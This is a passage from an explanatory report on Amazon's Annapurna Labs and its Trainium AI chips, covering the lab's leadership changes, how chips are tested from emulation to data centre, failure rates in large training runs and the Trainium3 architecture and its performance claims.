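Sinno left for Arm in August 2025, Cherney reported for Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter. He had worked at Arm before, according to Tom's Hardware. Arm had until then mostly licensed its designs to other companies, and it hired Sinno to help it develop complete chips of its own. Arm's chief executive had said in July that the company would put part of its profits into that effort, Wang wrote in *Arm reportedly hires Amazon AI exec to advance chip ambition*. Amazon thus lost one of its chip directors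 to a supplier, since Graviton is based on Arm's architecture.

Gadi Hutt, the other regular spokesman, seems to have left too. He was an early Annapurna employee who worked with the companies that used Amazon's chips, and DatacenterDynamics gave his title in 2025 as senior director for customer and product engineering. Circlo, a less established source than the others here, reported that he left within seven months of Sinno, which would be by about March 2026.

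These departures changed who speaks for the lab. Ávila quoted King and Carroll in February 2026, and Erlichman met King and Diamant in June. The departures don't show that the chip programme suffered. Trainium3 reached customers on schedule, about four months after Sinno left, though most of the work on it would have been finished before that departure. Any effect on design is more likely to appear in Trainium4 or later chips.

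### The move out of AWS

When Annapurna left AWS in December 2025, Jassy, by then Amazon's chief executive, put it in a group with the company's most ambitious AI models and its quantum computing research. He announced the change in a memo to employees, which Amazon published. DeSantis runs the group and reports to Jassy, while AWS has its own chief executive, Matt Garman.

DeSantis joined Amazon in 1998, when it was mainly an online bookshop, and led the launch of its rented virtual machines in 2006, according to Amazon's profile of him. He led the purchase of Annapurna in 2015 and was already managing it when Jassy wrote the memo. Since 2021 he had also run the AWS services that rent out computing power and storage, but those services stayed in AWS. The reorganisation therefore kept the chip designers under the same boss but separated them from the business that rents out their chips.

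Jassy said he wanted to free DeSantis to concentrate on the newer technologies, and that these would benefit from being developed together. A team that trains Amazon's own models can tell the chip designers where the hardware holds it back, and the designers can adapt the next chip. DeSantis told Schultz that Amazon's investment in chips could give its models an advantage in cost and performance. The memo also said that Rohit Prasad, who had led the work on Amazon's Nova models, was leaving, so Jassy needed a new head for that group anyway.

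Xie and colleagues, who write for Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, concluded in December 2026 that because Annapurna now sits outside AWS, it has its own profit-and-loss account. If so, AWS would in effect be Annapurna's customer, and Amazon would need an internal price for every chip passing between them. A separate account would also make it easier to judge the planned sales to other companies.

The inference is reasonable, but Jassy's memo doesn't confirm it, because it described who would report to whom and didn't mention accounts. A large company can keep separate books for a unit inside a division, or include a unit's results in those of a division it doesn't belong to. Erlichman visited six months after the change and wrote that revenue from renting out the chips still flowed through the cloud business. Annapurna may well have its own internal accounts, but outsiders can't use them to work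 out whether the chips make a profit.

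## What happens in the lab between a design and a working server?

Tours of the Austin lab, Amazon's own accounts and its job advertisements describe nearly every step from design to working server, though no visitor followed a single chip through the lab. One Annapurna Labs advertisement lists most of the steps in order: engineers check the design, run it on an emulator, power up the first chips, test them thoroughly and then support the finished servers in AWS data centres. Faults can enter at any step, and they usually cost more to fix the later someone finds them.

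### Specifying the system first

Annapurna's engineers design the full system first and then work backwards to the chip that would suit it best. They therefore have to decide early how many chips share a server, how the chips connect, how much power they get and how the heat escapes. The usual method is to design a chip, build a server around it and then write software for it. Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, said on Amazon's page about the lab that Annapurna "flipped the process on its head".

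Each deep, wire-filled steel box held eight of the first Trainium chips, according to Day and colleagues. For Trainium2, engineers replaced most of the cables with printed circuit boards and put only two chips in each box. A technician who opens a box for repair now takes two chips out of service instead of eight.

Annapurna also decides which parts of the chip to design itself. Chetan Kapoor, who ran AWS's accelerator products, told RedMonk (2024) that the team concentrates on the units that multiply matrices and on their connection to memory. The team can license more standard parts, such as power circuits and high-speed interfaces, from other companies, which gets the chip to market sooner.

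The biggest risk at this stage is specifying the wrong chip, because the engineers have to guess what AI models will need when the chip is ready. Sinno, the lab's engineering director until 2025, told SiliconANGLE that if a server took five years to deliver, two new generations of AI workloads might arrive in the meantime.

Bench tests can't catch that mistake, so Annapurna relies on evidence from customers. Anthropic described how its software ran on the first Trainium and suggested improvements for the second, Time reported. Trainium also has a built-in profiler, which records how the chip spends its time on customers' real jobs without interfering with them, according to Amazon. DeSantis said that power may limit one job, memory speed another and memory capacity a third. A chip tuned for only one of these jobs could perform poorly on the others.

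### Testing a chip before it exists

Once engineers have described the circuits in code, they can test the description before anyone makes the chip. A simulator is a program that calculates what the circuits would do. An emulator is a large machine that rearranges its own circuits to behave like the new chip. It is much faster than a simulator but still slower than the chip itself. An emulator typically runs at about a million cycles per second, so it takes about 17 minutes to reproduce one second of work by a chip that runs at a billion cycles per second.

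These tests find logic errors, such as two units writing to the same place in memory at once. They also let programmers start early. Saidi told SiliconANGLE that, for Graviton, his team could run a virtual machine in an emulator connected to a real Nitro card, and so check the new processor against hardware that AWS already used.

Trainium's engineers appear to work in a similar way. In one job advertisement for the team, Annapurna Labs asks for people who can run test plans in simulation and emulation and then on the physical chip. Laura Sharpless, a software engineering manager, said on Amazon's page that the team develops the chip and software in parallel and tests them together.

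An emulator reproduces a chip's logic, but not its heat or the electrical interference around it. Annapurna partly worked around this with Trainium2. Before TSMC had produced a working version, engineers mounted two chips of the previous generation on the new board, Day and colleagues reported. This let the engineers develop the control software and look for interference on the board, though not see how the new chip would behave.

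Engineers can fix an error found at this stage by changing code. If they find it after manufacture, they may need new masks, the patterned plates that TSMC uses to print each layer of the chip, and another production run. On an advanced process, that costs millions of dollars and takes months.

### Manufacture and the first test

TSMC makes the chips on wafers, silicon discs 12 inches across. Sinno showed Time a Trainium2 wafer of about 100 chips and, after dropping it, joked that it was "tens of thousands of dollars' worth of material". That works out to a few hundred dollars per chip. A finished chip costs much more because it also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory beside the processor, and an interposer, a base that carries signals between the two.

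Every wafer has some defective chips, since a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. Annapurna tests the chips while they are still on the wafer to avoid attaching expensive memory to bad ones. Moorhead, the analyst, said in Futurum Group's programme that a fixture at the factory in Taiwan runs neural networks on the whole wafer. He knew of wafer tests that check power and connections, but had never heard of one that runs neural networks. A neural network can expose faults that simpler checks miss, such as an arithmetic unit that sometimes returns the wrong number. If one chip in ten were bad, the test would save the cost of packaging ten chips from a wafer like Sinno's.

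Moorhead was describing the generation of the first Trainium. Later visitors did not mention the wafer test, so Annapurna may have changed it since.

### Bring-up

During bring-up, engineers power and check a newly manufactured chip for the first time. Erlichman saw the test rigs for this work, and Goldman watched an engineer start chips on test boards. Engineers normally limit the current at first so that a short circuit doesn't destroy the chip. They then check the voltages, start the clock that times the circuits and exchange simple messages with the chip. After that, they run memory tests, small programs and real AI models.

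Some of the rigs contain a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists. It powers some of the circuitry around the chip and lets engineers communicate with the chip. Kapoor told RedMonk that this setup began during the pandemic, when many engineers could not or did not want to come in. The chips existed only in the lab, so the team needed a secure way to reach them remotely.

Engineers use the voltage probes that Lesley noticed on a chip for the same kind of checking. A probe measures the voltage at one point, and the engineer works out the current from that reading.

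Small differences matter because the currents are large. A chip that uses 500 watts at 0.8 volts draws 625 amperes. A resistance of just 0.0001 ohms in the path of that current lowers the voltage reaching the circuits by about 0.06 volts, or 8% of the supply. A low reading at only one point suggests a poor connection, or a part of the chip that draws more current than the designers expected.

Annapurna's advertisement lists three other instruments for bring-up. An oscilloscope plots a voltage over time, showing dips too brief for an ordinary meter to detect. A logic analyser records many digital signals at once as ones and zeros. A protocol analyser decodes the traffic on a connection into messages, which helps when two parts both work but fail to communicate correctly.

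When a test fails, engineers can narrow down the cause by comparing samples. A failure in only one sample is probably a manufacturing defect, while the same failure in every sample probably comes from the design or the software. When Anthropic tried the first Trainium over a weekend, one of its employees found a flaw in the compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chip, according to Semafor. The flaw was slowing the chip down, and Annapurna could fix it without changing the hardware. Engineers can sometimes work around a design error in software too, but otherwise they need a new version of the chip.

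Kapoor said that whoever designs a piece of hardware at Annapurna also brings it up and tests it, so that no information gets lost between two teams. But a designer who misunderstood a requirement may test for the wrong thing. Annapurna also advertises for specialist validation engineers, so designers evidently don't do all the testing.

### Dead chips and marginal chips

A marginal chip, which works in some conditions and fails in others, is harder to deal with than a dead chip, which fails every time and can be discarded. A marginal chip can pass a test on a cool workbench and then fail months later in a hot server.

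The difference is often timing. If a chip's clock ticks a billion times a second, each signal has one nanosecond to get from one circuit to the next. Suppose the slowest path takes 0.95 nanoseconds. The chip works, but if heat or a dip in voltage slows that path by 6%, the signal takes 1.007 nanoseconds and misses the tick. The receiving circuit then keeps the old value, and the calculation continues with a wrong number. Sometimes the program crashes, which reveals the fault, but if it is training a model, the error may affect the model without anyone noticing.

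Engineers vary the voltage and temperature to find such chips. Amazon's page describes workstations with special equipment for changing both. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a weak path fails sooner. Temperature is less straightforward. Heat slows signals in the wires, but at the low voltages of modern chips some transistors are slowest when cold, so engineers need to test both extremes. The results for three chips might look like this:

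| Supply voltage | Healthy chip | Marginal chip | Dead chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% above normal | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Normal | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 5% below normal | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 15% below normal | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A marginal chip looks healthy at normal voltage, and the difference appears only when the engineer lowers the voltage. The chip may still be usable at a slower clock speed or a slightly higher voltage, though a higher voltage produces more heat and wears the chip out faster.

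### Repairs, boards and servers

Near the engineer who was starting up chips, Goldman saw another at a microscope with a soldering iron, "delicately adjusting tiny chip components". These were presumably parts around the chip, such as resistors and capacitors, since the billions of transistors inside it are far too small to solder. If a board has the wrong resistor, an engineer can replace it and repeat the test the same day. If the repair works, engineers make the same change in the next version of the board.

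The lab has an unusual range of tools for such work. SiliconANGLE reported seeing 3D printing and hand-held power tools, and Day and colleagues reported that engineers readily go to the hardware chain Home Depot for a drill press. The lab works this way partly because Amazon hopes to bring out chips faster by sending hardware to outside suppliers less often.

The chips go onto custom boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks. Each stage brings new kinds of fault. Signals in neighbouring wires can disturb each other, and connectors can work loose. A gap in the thermal paste, which carries heat away from the chip, can make the chip overheat. Sinno told Semafor that moving components slightly can save power by shortening the distance electricity travels. But packing them closely makes them harder to cool.

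Engineers test the chip, then the board and then the server. If a server fails after all its chips and boards have passed, they can start by checking the connections and the parts that the boards share, instead of checking every component.

### The Quiet Lab and the Loud Lab

Visitors described two lab rooms, although Amazon's page lists three. Two sets of doors with a small vestibule between them separate the Quiet Lab from the offices. Inside, SiliconANGLE found rows of workstations, shelves of tools and spare parts reaching nearly to the ceiling, and surprisingly few people.

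Engineers in Canada and Israel run diagnostics remotely, and staff in Austin can change a cable or a board for them. Israel is eight hours ahead of Texas for most of the year, so engineers there can keep using a chip when it is night in Austin. Sinno said this collaboration between on-site and remote staff cuts months or even years from development, but the article gives no comparison to support that.

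The Loud Lab needs powerful fans to cool full servers, and Sinno had to shout over them to tell Time's reporter about a rack of 64 Trainium2 chips, which was running as it would in a data centre. Some faults appear only at this scale, when all the chips draw power at once, every connection carries data, and heat builds up in a way that a single chip on a bench can't reproduce.

Visitors described the division of work between the two rooms differently. SiliconANGLE wrote that near-final products go to the Quiet Lab and that AWS tests its "next big thing" in the Loud Lab. Goldman saw chips starting up in the Quiet Lab and servers under stress in the Loud Lab. The division probably depends more on size than on novelty, because a chip on a test board needs little cooling and a full rack needs a lot. Day and colleagues noticed four pairs of capped pipes hanging from the Loud Lab's ceiling, ready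 for future chips that fans alone can't cool.

Ávila described the work on the 144-chip UltraServers in February 2026 as both a test of the chips' longevity and a routine check before delivery, but these are different tests. A longevity test runs hardware long enough, or in harsh enough conditions, to show how it wears out, while a delivery check looks for defects in one particular machine. Weak parts tend to fail early, so running a machine hard for a few days can make them fail in the lab instead of during a customer's training run.

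A check at delivery shows little about how long the chips will last. If each chip failed once every five years on average, an UltraServer would have a failure about every 13 days, and a week-long test would more likely than not show none. Engineers can learn about wear sooner by raising the temperature and voltage.

The Austin lab is also too small to check every UltraServer. Almost 700 are needed to hold 100,000 chips, and testing ten at a time for a week each would take well over a year. Ávila therefore probably saw early machines or a sample, and most servers must have their final tests elsewhere. Annapurna Labs' job advertisement *Product Test Engineer* supports this, as it describes first-boot tests and high-volume checks in a production environment.

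### Release to data centres

AWS starts with a small number of machines, which limits the damage if the lab has missed a fault. When customers first got access to Trainium3 on 2 December 2025, the company had recently installed it in only a few data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Rushes Out Latest AI Chip to Take On Nvidia, Google* (2025). Dave Brown, an AWS vice president, expected to expand "very, very quickly" early in 2026. Trainium2 also went to Ohio and a few other places before Amazon's main data centres.

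According to SiliconANGLE, Saidi said while discussing Graviton that a chip can get from the planning stages to one of AWS's development data centres in weeks. Design and manufacture take many months, so Saidi probably meant the time after the first working samples arrive.

### Why one failure matters

In a large training run, each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips keep exchanging results. If one stops, the others soon have to wait for it, so a run with more chips stops more often.

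Suppose again that each chip fails once in five years on average. Five years contain about 2.63 million minutes, so 100,000 chips would have a failure every 26 minutes:

| Number of chips | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years |
| 16 (one server) | 16 weeks |
| 144 (one UltraServer) | 13 days |
| 10,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes |
| 500,000 | 5 minutes |

The five-year figure is an illustration. Moorhead learned on his tour that Annapurna designs its chips and connectors to last ten years, but a design life is the age parts should reach before they wear out, and some will fail at random long before then. Even if each chip failed only once in ten years, 100,000 of them would have a failure every 53 minutes on average, and power supplies, cables and network equipment would add more.

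Developers limit the loss by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the training run's state. A checkpoint includes the model's parameters, the training program's record of its recent adjustments and its place in the data. After a failure, the system replaces the faulty chip, loads the latest checkpoint and repeats only the work done since then. Carroll's warning that developers might have to start from scratch applies to a run with no usable checkpoint.

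Saving also takes time, so developers have to choose how often to do it. Suppose each save takes one minute and a failure occurs every 26 minutes on average. The table shows how long the run would need for one hour of useful progress, assuming that nothing else fails during a restart:

| Training time between saves | Time to replace the chip and restart | Time needed for one hour of progress |
|---|---|---|
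| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 4 hours 47 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 1 hour 25 minutes |

With hourly saves, only about one attempt in ten would reach the next save without a failure. Saving every ten minutes helps a lot, but the run still takes nearly three times as long as it should if each repair lasts half an hour. Annapurna's automatic replacement of suspect chips matters because the run doesn't have to wait for a technician. If a warning comes before the chip fails, the run may also have time to save.

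AWS advertises further protection for Trainium3. The links between chips have spare lanes, the system detects failures within seconds, and technicians can replace parts while the machine is running. AWS says that jobs keep running and that customers lose minutes instead of days. Spare lanes can keep a job going when a link breaks, but when a chip fails, its share of the calculation is lost, so some loss is hard to avoid. The advertisement includes no failure rates to show how well the system works.

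Software can fail too, and AWS keeps changing it after the chips are in service. Chen and Patel reported that Trainium has up to 80,000 processor cores set aside for automated quality control. If these are Trainium3 cores, at eight per chip, that would be up to 10,000 chips. Chen and Patel's team still ran into a couple of bugs during a few weeks of testing, but found the experience "great" overall.

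The lab also works on faults found after chips enter service. Annapurna Labs expects its memory engineers to help debug older chips in factories and data centres, and to collect data from machines in use. A fault that affects one chip in 10,000 may never appear among the samples in Austin, but about ten chips in a group of 100,000 would have it.

### How long development takes

Annapurna's managers have given very different development times. Carroll said the first Trainium took about 18 months and the second nine, a pace the company was trying to maintain. Bshara told Goldman that a leading AI chip takes 18 to 36 months to deliver. If they were counting the same work, Trainium2 took half the minimum Bshara gave.

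Bshara and Carroll were probably counting different things. Bshara was explaining why Annapurna needs advice from demanding customers such as Anthropic. That advice is most useful before the design is settled, so his 18 to 36 months probably run from the first decisions about a chip to its delivery. The release dates show that Carroll's nine months cover only part of that period. Manufacturing and packaging an advanced chip takes about four months, which would leave five for everything else. That might be enough to finish a design that was already far along, or to test the first samples, but hardly enough to do both as well as the early planning.

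The time between releases is a third measure. Day and colleagues reported in 2024 that Amazon aimed to release a new chip about every 18 months. This interval can be shorter than the time needed to develop a chip, because projects can overlap. If each chip took 30 months and a new project began every 12, the company would release one a year, with two or three in progress at any time. Amazon overlaps its projects. It announced Trainium3 in the same month that Trainium2 reached customers, and was already designing Trainium4 when Ávila visited, about two months after Trainium3's release.

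Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 in 2027, so it too will miss the nine-month interval between releases, which would have put it in September 2026. Trainium3SR, which Xie and colleagues called one of the biggest surprises of AWS's December 2026 conference, uses the existing Trainium3. Even if Trainium4 arrives in January, at least ten months will have passed since Ávila reported that its design was under way. A later launch would bring that time closer to Bshara's range.

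## How does Trainium3 work, and where do its gains come from?

Trainium3 does nearly twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as Trainium2 and reads its memory 1.7 times as fast. The 4.4-fold gain that Erlichman reported and attributed to smaller transistors is for a whole UltraServer, and the newer UltraServer has more than twice as many chips as the older one.

### The parts of a core

A Trainium3 chip has eight cores, each with its own engines and fast memory. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a manual for programmers who control the chip directly, describes four engines that calculate:

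- The tensor engine multiplies matrices on a grid of 128 by 128 units, the same size as in the first Trainium.
- The vector engine handles calculations in which each result depends on several numbers, such as an average.
- The scalar engine applies a function to each number separately.
- The GpSimd engine runs ordinary C++ code for jobs that don't suit the other three.

The tensor engine accounts for more than 80% of the arithmetic and power in modern language models, according to Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*. But the chip's engines run at the same time, and a slow one can hold up the rest. In attention, the step where a language model weighs how relevant other tokens are to the current one, the chip has to calculate many exponentials between two matrix multiplications. Trainium3's vector engine calculates four times as many per clock cycle as Trainium2's, so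 the tensor engine spends less time waiting.

The chip keeps its data in three kinds of memory. The largest, the HBM beside the processor, holds 144 gigabytes. Each core also has two much smaller and faster blocks of SRAM. One, the state buffer, holds 32 megabytes of data that the engines are about to use, and the other, the partial sum buffer, holds 2 megabytes of results from the grid. Another 128 DMA (direct memory access) engines move data between these memories while the other engines calculate.

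### One multiplication, step by step

The largest multiplication a core can do with a single 8-bit instruction is a matrix of 128 rows and 512 columns by one of 512 rows and 512 columns.

1. The DMA engines copy both matrices from HBM into the state buffer.
2. The tensor engine loads the first matrix into the grid and holds it there. The matrix has 65,536 numbers and the grid has 16,384 units, so each unit holds four.
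3. The second matrix streams through the grid, one column per clock cycle. Each unit multiplies its four numbers by the four that arrive and adds up the products.
4. The totals go into the partial sum buffer. If the matrices are part of a larger multiplication, the core repeats the process with the next pair of blocks and adds the new totals to the old ones. Rows of 4,096 numbers would take eight rounds.
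5. The vector or scalar engine does any further calculation on the totals and puts the results in the state buffer for the next step. If they don't fit there, the DMA engines move them to HBM.

The third step does 33.6 million multiplications in 512 cycles. At 2.4 billion cycles a second, that takes 213 nanoseconds, plus a short time to load and fill the grid. In each cycle, a core does 65,536 multiplications and as many additions, so the chip's eight cores together do 2,517 trillion operations a second, the rate that AWS advertises.

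That rate applies only to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, each unit does one multiplication per cycle instead of four. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, which is coarse for model parameters that range from tiny to large. Trainium3 therefore gives each group of 32 numbers a shared scale factor matched to their size, so small and large numbers both keep more detail.

### Why moving data takes longer than arithmetic

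The two matrices in the example take up about 328,000 bytes, excluding the scale factors. HBM delivers 4.9 terabytes a second to the whole chip, or about 0.6 to each core. At that speed, the core takes 535 nanoseconds to fetch the matrices, two and a half times as long as it takes to multiply them. To keep the grid busy, the core has to reuse data already in the state buffer.

Trainium3 can do 514 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Prefill makes it easy to do that many, because the chip uses each parameter for many tokens of the prompt. Decode for a single user allows only one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

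Companies that serve models therefore handle many users' requests together, so that the chip can use each parameter several times after reading it once. They can also store the parameters in 4 bits and let the chip expand them to 8 bits on arrival. AWS says Trainium3 has hardware for this, which doubles the rate at which parameters load. The table shows how much of the chip's peak arithmetic the memory could then supply, counting only the reading of parameters:

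| Requests handled together | Parameters stored in 8 bits | Parameters stored in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 6% | 12% |
| 64 | 25% | 50% |
| 257 | 100% | 100% |

Many recent models need far more requests than this because they use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Amazon's model Ergo, released in December 2026, uses eight of its 256 main experts for each token, according to Xie and colleagues. Each expert therefore handles one token in 32 on average, so the model would need about 8,200 requests at once to keep the grid fully busy with 8-bit parameters.

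AWS claimed an "improved memory-to-compute balance" for Trainium3 in *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). The chip's specifications support this for 16-bit numbers, where it can do 137 operations for each byte it reads from memory, down from 230 on Trainium2. For 8-bit numbers, the figure rose from 448 to 514 because computing speed increased more than memory bandwidth. To get a better balance when computing with 8-bit numbers, customers have to store their model's parameters in 4 bits.

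### Tiles instead of threads

A GPU divides its work among thousands of threads, which are sequences of instructions that each handle a small part of the data. This suited graphics, where each thread could calculate the colour of one pixel. When some threads are waiting for memory, the GPU runs others.

Trainium instead works on tiles, which are rectangular blocks of a matrix, and one instruction can start all 33.6 million multiplications in the example. In *AWS Challenger* (2026), Chen, Shan and Gao contrast this with the GPU's "sea of threads". Patel and colleagues point out that Trainium also has a few large cores rather than a GPU's many small ones, so it needs less circuitry to coordinate them.

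The drawback is that software has to plan more of the work. According to AWS's *NeuronCore-v3 Architecture*, software manages the on-chip SRAM in Trainium2, and Trainium3 works the same way. The compiler or the programmer decides where each tile goes and when it moves, and a poor plan leaves the grid idle. A GPU's caches automatically keep recently used data nearby, although programmers who want top speed still have to plan much of the data movement themselves.

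The two designs have also grown more alike since Nvidia added matrix units. Chen and colleagues describe how Nvidia later added hardware for moving tiles and then a special memory for accumulating results, which do roughly the same jobs as Trainium's DMA engines and partial sum buffer.

Trainium still seems to have an advantage in moving small amounts of data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it reached its full memory speed with small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do. Bshara, Diamant and other Annapurna engineers explained the design to the testers and helped validate the experiments. That probably made the tests more accurate, but it also gave Amazon a role in testing its own chip. The test software is open source, so others can repeat the tests.

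### What changed from Trainium2

Most of the figures below come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*, which compares the two chips. Patel and colleagues identified the manufacturing processes and the cooling of Trainium3.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | N5 (5-nanometre class) | N3P (3-nanometre class) | |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,299 trillion | 2,517 trillion | 1.9 times |
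| 16-bit operations per second | 667 trillion | 671 trillion | almost none |
| HBM capacity | 96 GB | 144 GB | 1.5 times |
| HBM bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 1.7 times |
| State buffers, all cores | 224 MB | 256 MB | 1.14 times |
| Links to other chips | 1.28 TB/s | 2.56 TB/s | 2 times |
| Chips per UltraServer | 64 | 64 or 144 | up to 2.25 times |
| Cooling | Air | Air (64 chips) or liquid (144 chips) | |

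Fans cooled the Trainium2 racks that Semafor's reporter saw. The larger Trainium3 machine cools its AI chips, main processors and some of its switches with liquid, and the rest with fans. The capped pipes in the Loud Lab were probably for machines like this one.

AWS's pages differ on some details. The programmers' guide lists HBM bandwidth as 4.7 terabytes a second, and its 16-bit rate for one core implies about 630 trillion operations a second for the chip. These differences are too small to change the comparison.

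The 16-bit row matters most to customers who train models the usual way. Patel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic has the skill to train with 8-bit numbers but that the average developer knows only how to use 16-bit ones. For that developer, Trainium3 offers more memory and faster links but almost no extra arithmetic speed per chip.

All these rates are also maximums. AWS told Patel and colleagues that hand-tuned training code could sustain about 60% of the 16-bit maximum on ordinary models and over 40% on mixture-of-experts models. Without hand-tuning, the figures were 43% and 20 to 30%, respectively.

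Several of the improvements depended on other companies' parts. The bandwidth rose because Amazon replaced Samsung's memory with faster chips from SK Hynix and Micron. The links doubled in speed because Annapurna moved to a newer version of PCIe, an industry standard for connecting computer parts, and licensed the circuits for it from Synopsys. Annapurna designed the chip's logic, and Alchip, a Taiwanese firm, turned it into a physical layout and designed the package. Marvell had done that work for Trainium2 but lost the job after delays, according to Patel and colleagues.

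Trainium3's package has the same layout as its predecessor's, with two pieces of silicon that do the calculating. That is why Erlichman saw almost no difference between the chips King held up.

### How the chips in an UltraServer are connected

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each they would fill the HBM of eight Trainium3 chips, before counting the memory needed for users' requests. The chips that share a model exchange results over the UltraServer's links, which are much faster than an ordinary data-centre network.

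Trainium2's UltraServer connects its 64 chips in a cube-shaped network, four chips along each side. Each chip links to six neighbours, and chips on each face of the cube also link to those on the opposite face. Data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. The average route is about three links long, and the longest is six.

This works well when chips exchange data mainly with their neighbours. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, the experts that process a token may be on any of the chips, so every chip has to send data to every other, and many transfers compete for the same links.

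For Trainium3, Annapurna added switches, which pass data between chips that have no direct link. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes two versions. The smaller has four servers with 16 chips each, and the larger has 36 servers with four chips each. Each version takes up two racks. Patel and colleagues count 368 switches in the larger one.

AWS calls these networks "all-to-all", but the first switches had too few connections for every chip to reach every other in one step. Patel and colleagues worked out the number of steps, or hops, in each version:

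| Destination | 64-chip version | 144-chip version |
|---|---|---|
| Same rack, same group of switches | 1 | 1 |
| Same rack, different group | 2 | 3 |
| Other rack, different group | 3 | 4 |

They expected Amazon to replace these switches fairly quickly with larger ones that need fewer hops. They also thought the extra hops would add little time, because Trainium3 can forward data automatically and send it straight from one chip's SRAM to another's. Unlike a GPU, Trainium3 also handles communication and arithmetic on separate cores.

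The limited bandwidth between racks may matter more. Each chip has 144 active link lanes and 16 spares. Of the active lanes, 64 lead to chips on the same board, 64 to the rest of the rack and only 16 to the other rack. In the larger, 144-chip UltraServer, half of the chips are in the other rack. If every chip sent the same amount of data to every other, half of the traffic would have to use a ninth of the active lanes. Engineers can avoid this by putting a complete set of experts in each rack. In that respect, the UltraServer is more like two closely linked 72-chip machines than one large machine.

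AWS's comparison of the chips lists a link speed of 2.56 terabytes a second, which corresponds to all 160 lanes in both directions. Without the spare lanes, the speed is 2.3 terabytes a second. *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*, AWS's product page, gives 2 terabytes a second.

Even with fast links, communication between chips is slow compared with arithmetic. Amazon puts the delay between chips at just under 10 microseconds, enough time for a core to do 47 of the multiplications described above. Patel and colleagues expected 64 chips to be enough for serving mixture-of-experts models with two or three trillion parameters, and saw a clear benefit from 144 chips only for models with more than four trillion.

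### Where the 4.4-fold gain comes from

The smaller transistors let engineers fit more logic into the same space, as Erlichman wrote, but AWS has always applied the 4.4x figure to whole UltraServers. In its launch notice, AWS says the new UltraServers deliver "up to 4.4x higher performance" than the old ones.

More than half of the 144-chip Trainium3 machine's speed gain over the Trainium2 UltraServer comes from adding chips. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances are generally available* (2024) puts the Trainium2 UltraServer at 83.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. The Trainium3 machine does 362 quadrillion, 4.4 times as many. It has 2.25 times as many chips, each 1.94 times as fast, which multiply to give the 4.4-fold gain.

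At AWS's stated speed per chip, 64 chips match the Trainium2 UltraServer's 83.2 quadrillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware lists 48, which would make the increase in chips threefold, but 48 chips would fall well short of that speed.

The 4.4-times figure also doesn't apply to every Trainium3 UltraServer. The 64-chip version is only 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor, and Patel and colleagues expected it to account for most of the Trainium3 chips deployed in 2026. It is air-cooled, so Amazon can put it in data centres that aren't ready for liquid cooling.

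The other published figures make sense once it is clear what each one compares:

| What is compared | Gain over Trainium2 | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, one chip | 1.0 | AWS specifications |
| 8-bit arithmetic, one chip | 1.9 | Ávila's "doubling" |
| Output per chip, running GPT-OSS | 3 | Amazon's test |
| Response speed, running GPT-OSS | 4 | Amazon's test |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 144 chips against 64 | 4.4 | AWS's launch notice and Erlichman |

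Ávila reported that Trainium3 was "touted as doubling" its predecessor's capabilities, which is accurate for a single chip at 8-bit precision. In June 2025, before the launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that AWS expected Trainium3 to have twice the performance of Trainium2.

Erlichman's other figure, "up to four times", is harder to trace because he didn't say what it measured. He may have rounded down the 4.4, or he may have taken the figure from Amazon's launch article, which reports that GPT-OSS, a model OpenAI released for anyone to use, responded four times as fast on the new UltraServers. Either way, the figure doesn't measure the gain from one chip's smaller transistors.

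Amazon's tests with GPT-OSS also found that Trainium3 produced three times as much output per chip as Trainium2, a larger gain than the increase in arithmetic speed, memory speed or link speed alone. The number format probably explains much of this. OpenAI released the model with most of its parameters in a 4-bit format that Trainium3 supports in hardware and Trainium2 does not. Reading half as much data 1.7 times as fast could make the model run up to 3.4 times as fast. A model with 8-bit parameters might gain less.

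The shrink can explain at most the 1.9-fold gain in 8-bit arithmetic, and even that gain had several causes. Patel and colleagues credit the team with doubling the 8-bit rate in the same area and power budget. Besides moving to the new process, the team left the 16-bit rate alone, arranged the circuits more efficiently, used its own library of basic circuits and improved the power supply. Annapurna used the smaller transistors to do more in each cycle, and the grid's clock speed hardly changed. Both chips have eight cores with grids of the same size, so a faster clock would have raised the 16-bit rate too.

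The process helped the on-chip memory much less. SRAM cells barely shrank between TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre generations, which is probably why the state buffers grew by only 14%.

Amazon's claims about energy are less consistent. The company says in its launch article that the new UltraServers are four times as energy-efficient as the old ones, and that the chip is 40% more efficient than earlier generations. If a machine did 4.4 times the work at four times the efficiency, its 144 chips would use only 10% more power than the old machine's 64. Each chip would then need about half as much power as a Trainium2 while doing nearly twice the arithmetic. A single step in manufacturing can't plausibly deliver that. The 40% figure is more believable for peak arithmetic. It would mean that each chip uses nearly 40% more power than before, which would help explain the liquid cooling. The fourfold figure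 may come from a test with a particular model, where 4-bit parameters and faster links would also improve efficiency.

### Trainium3SR

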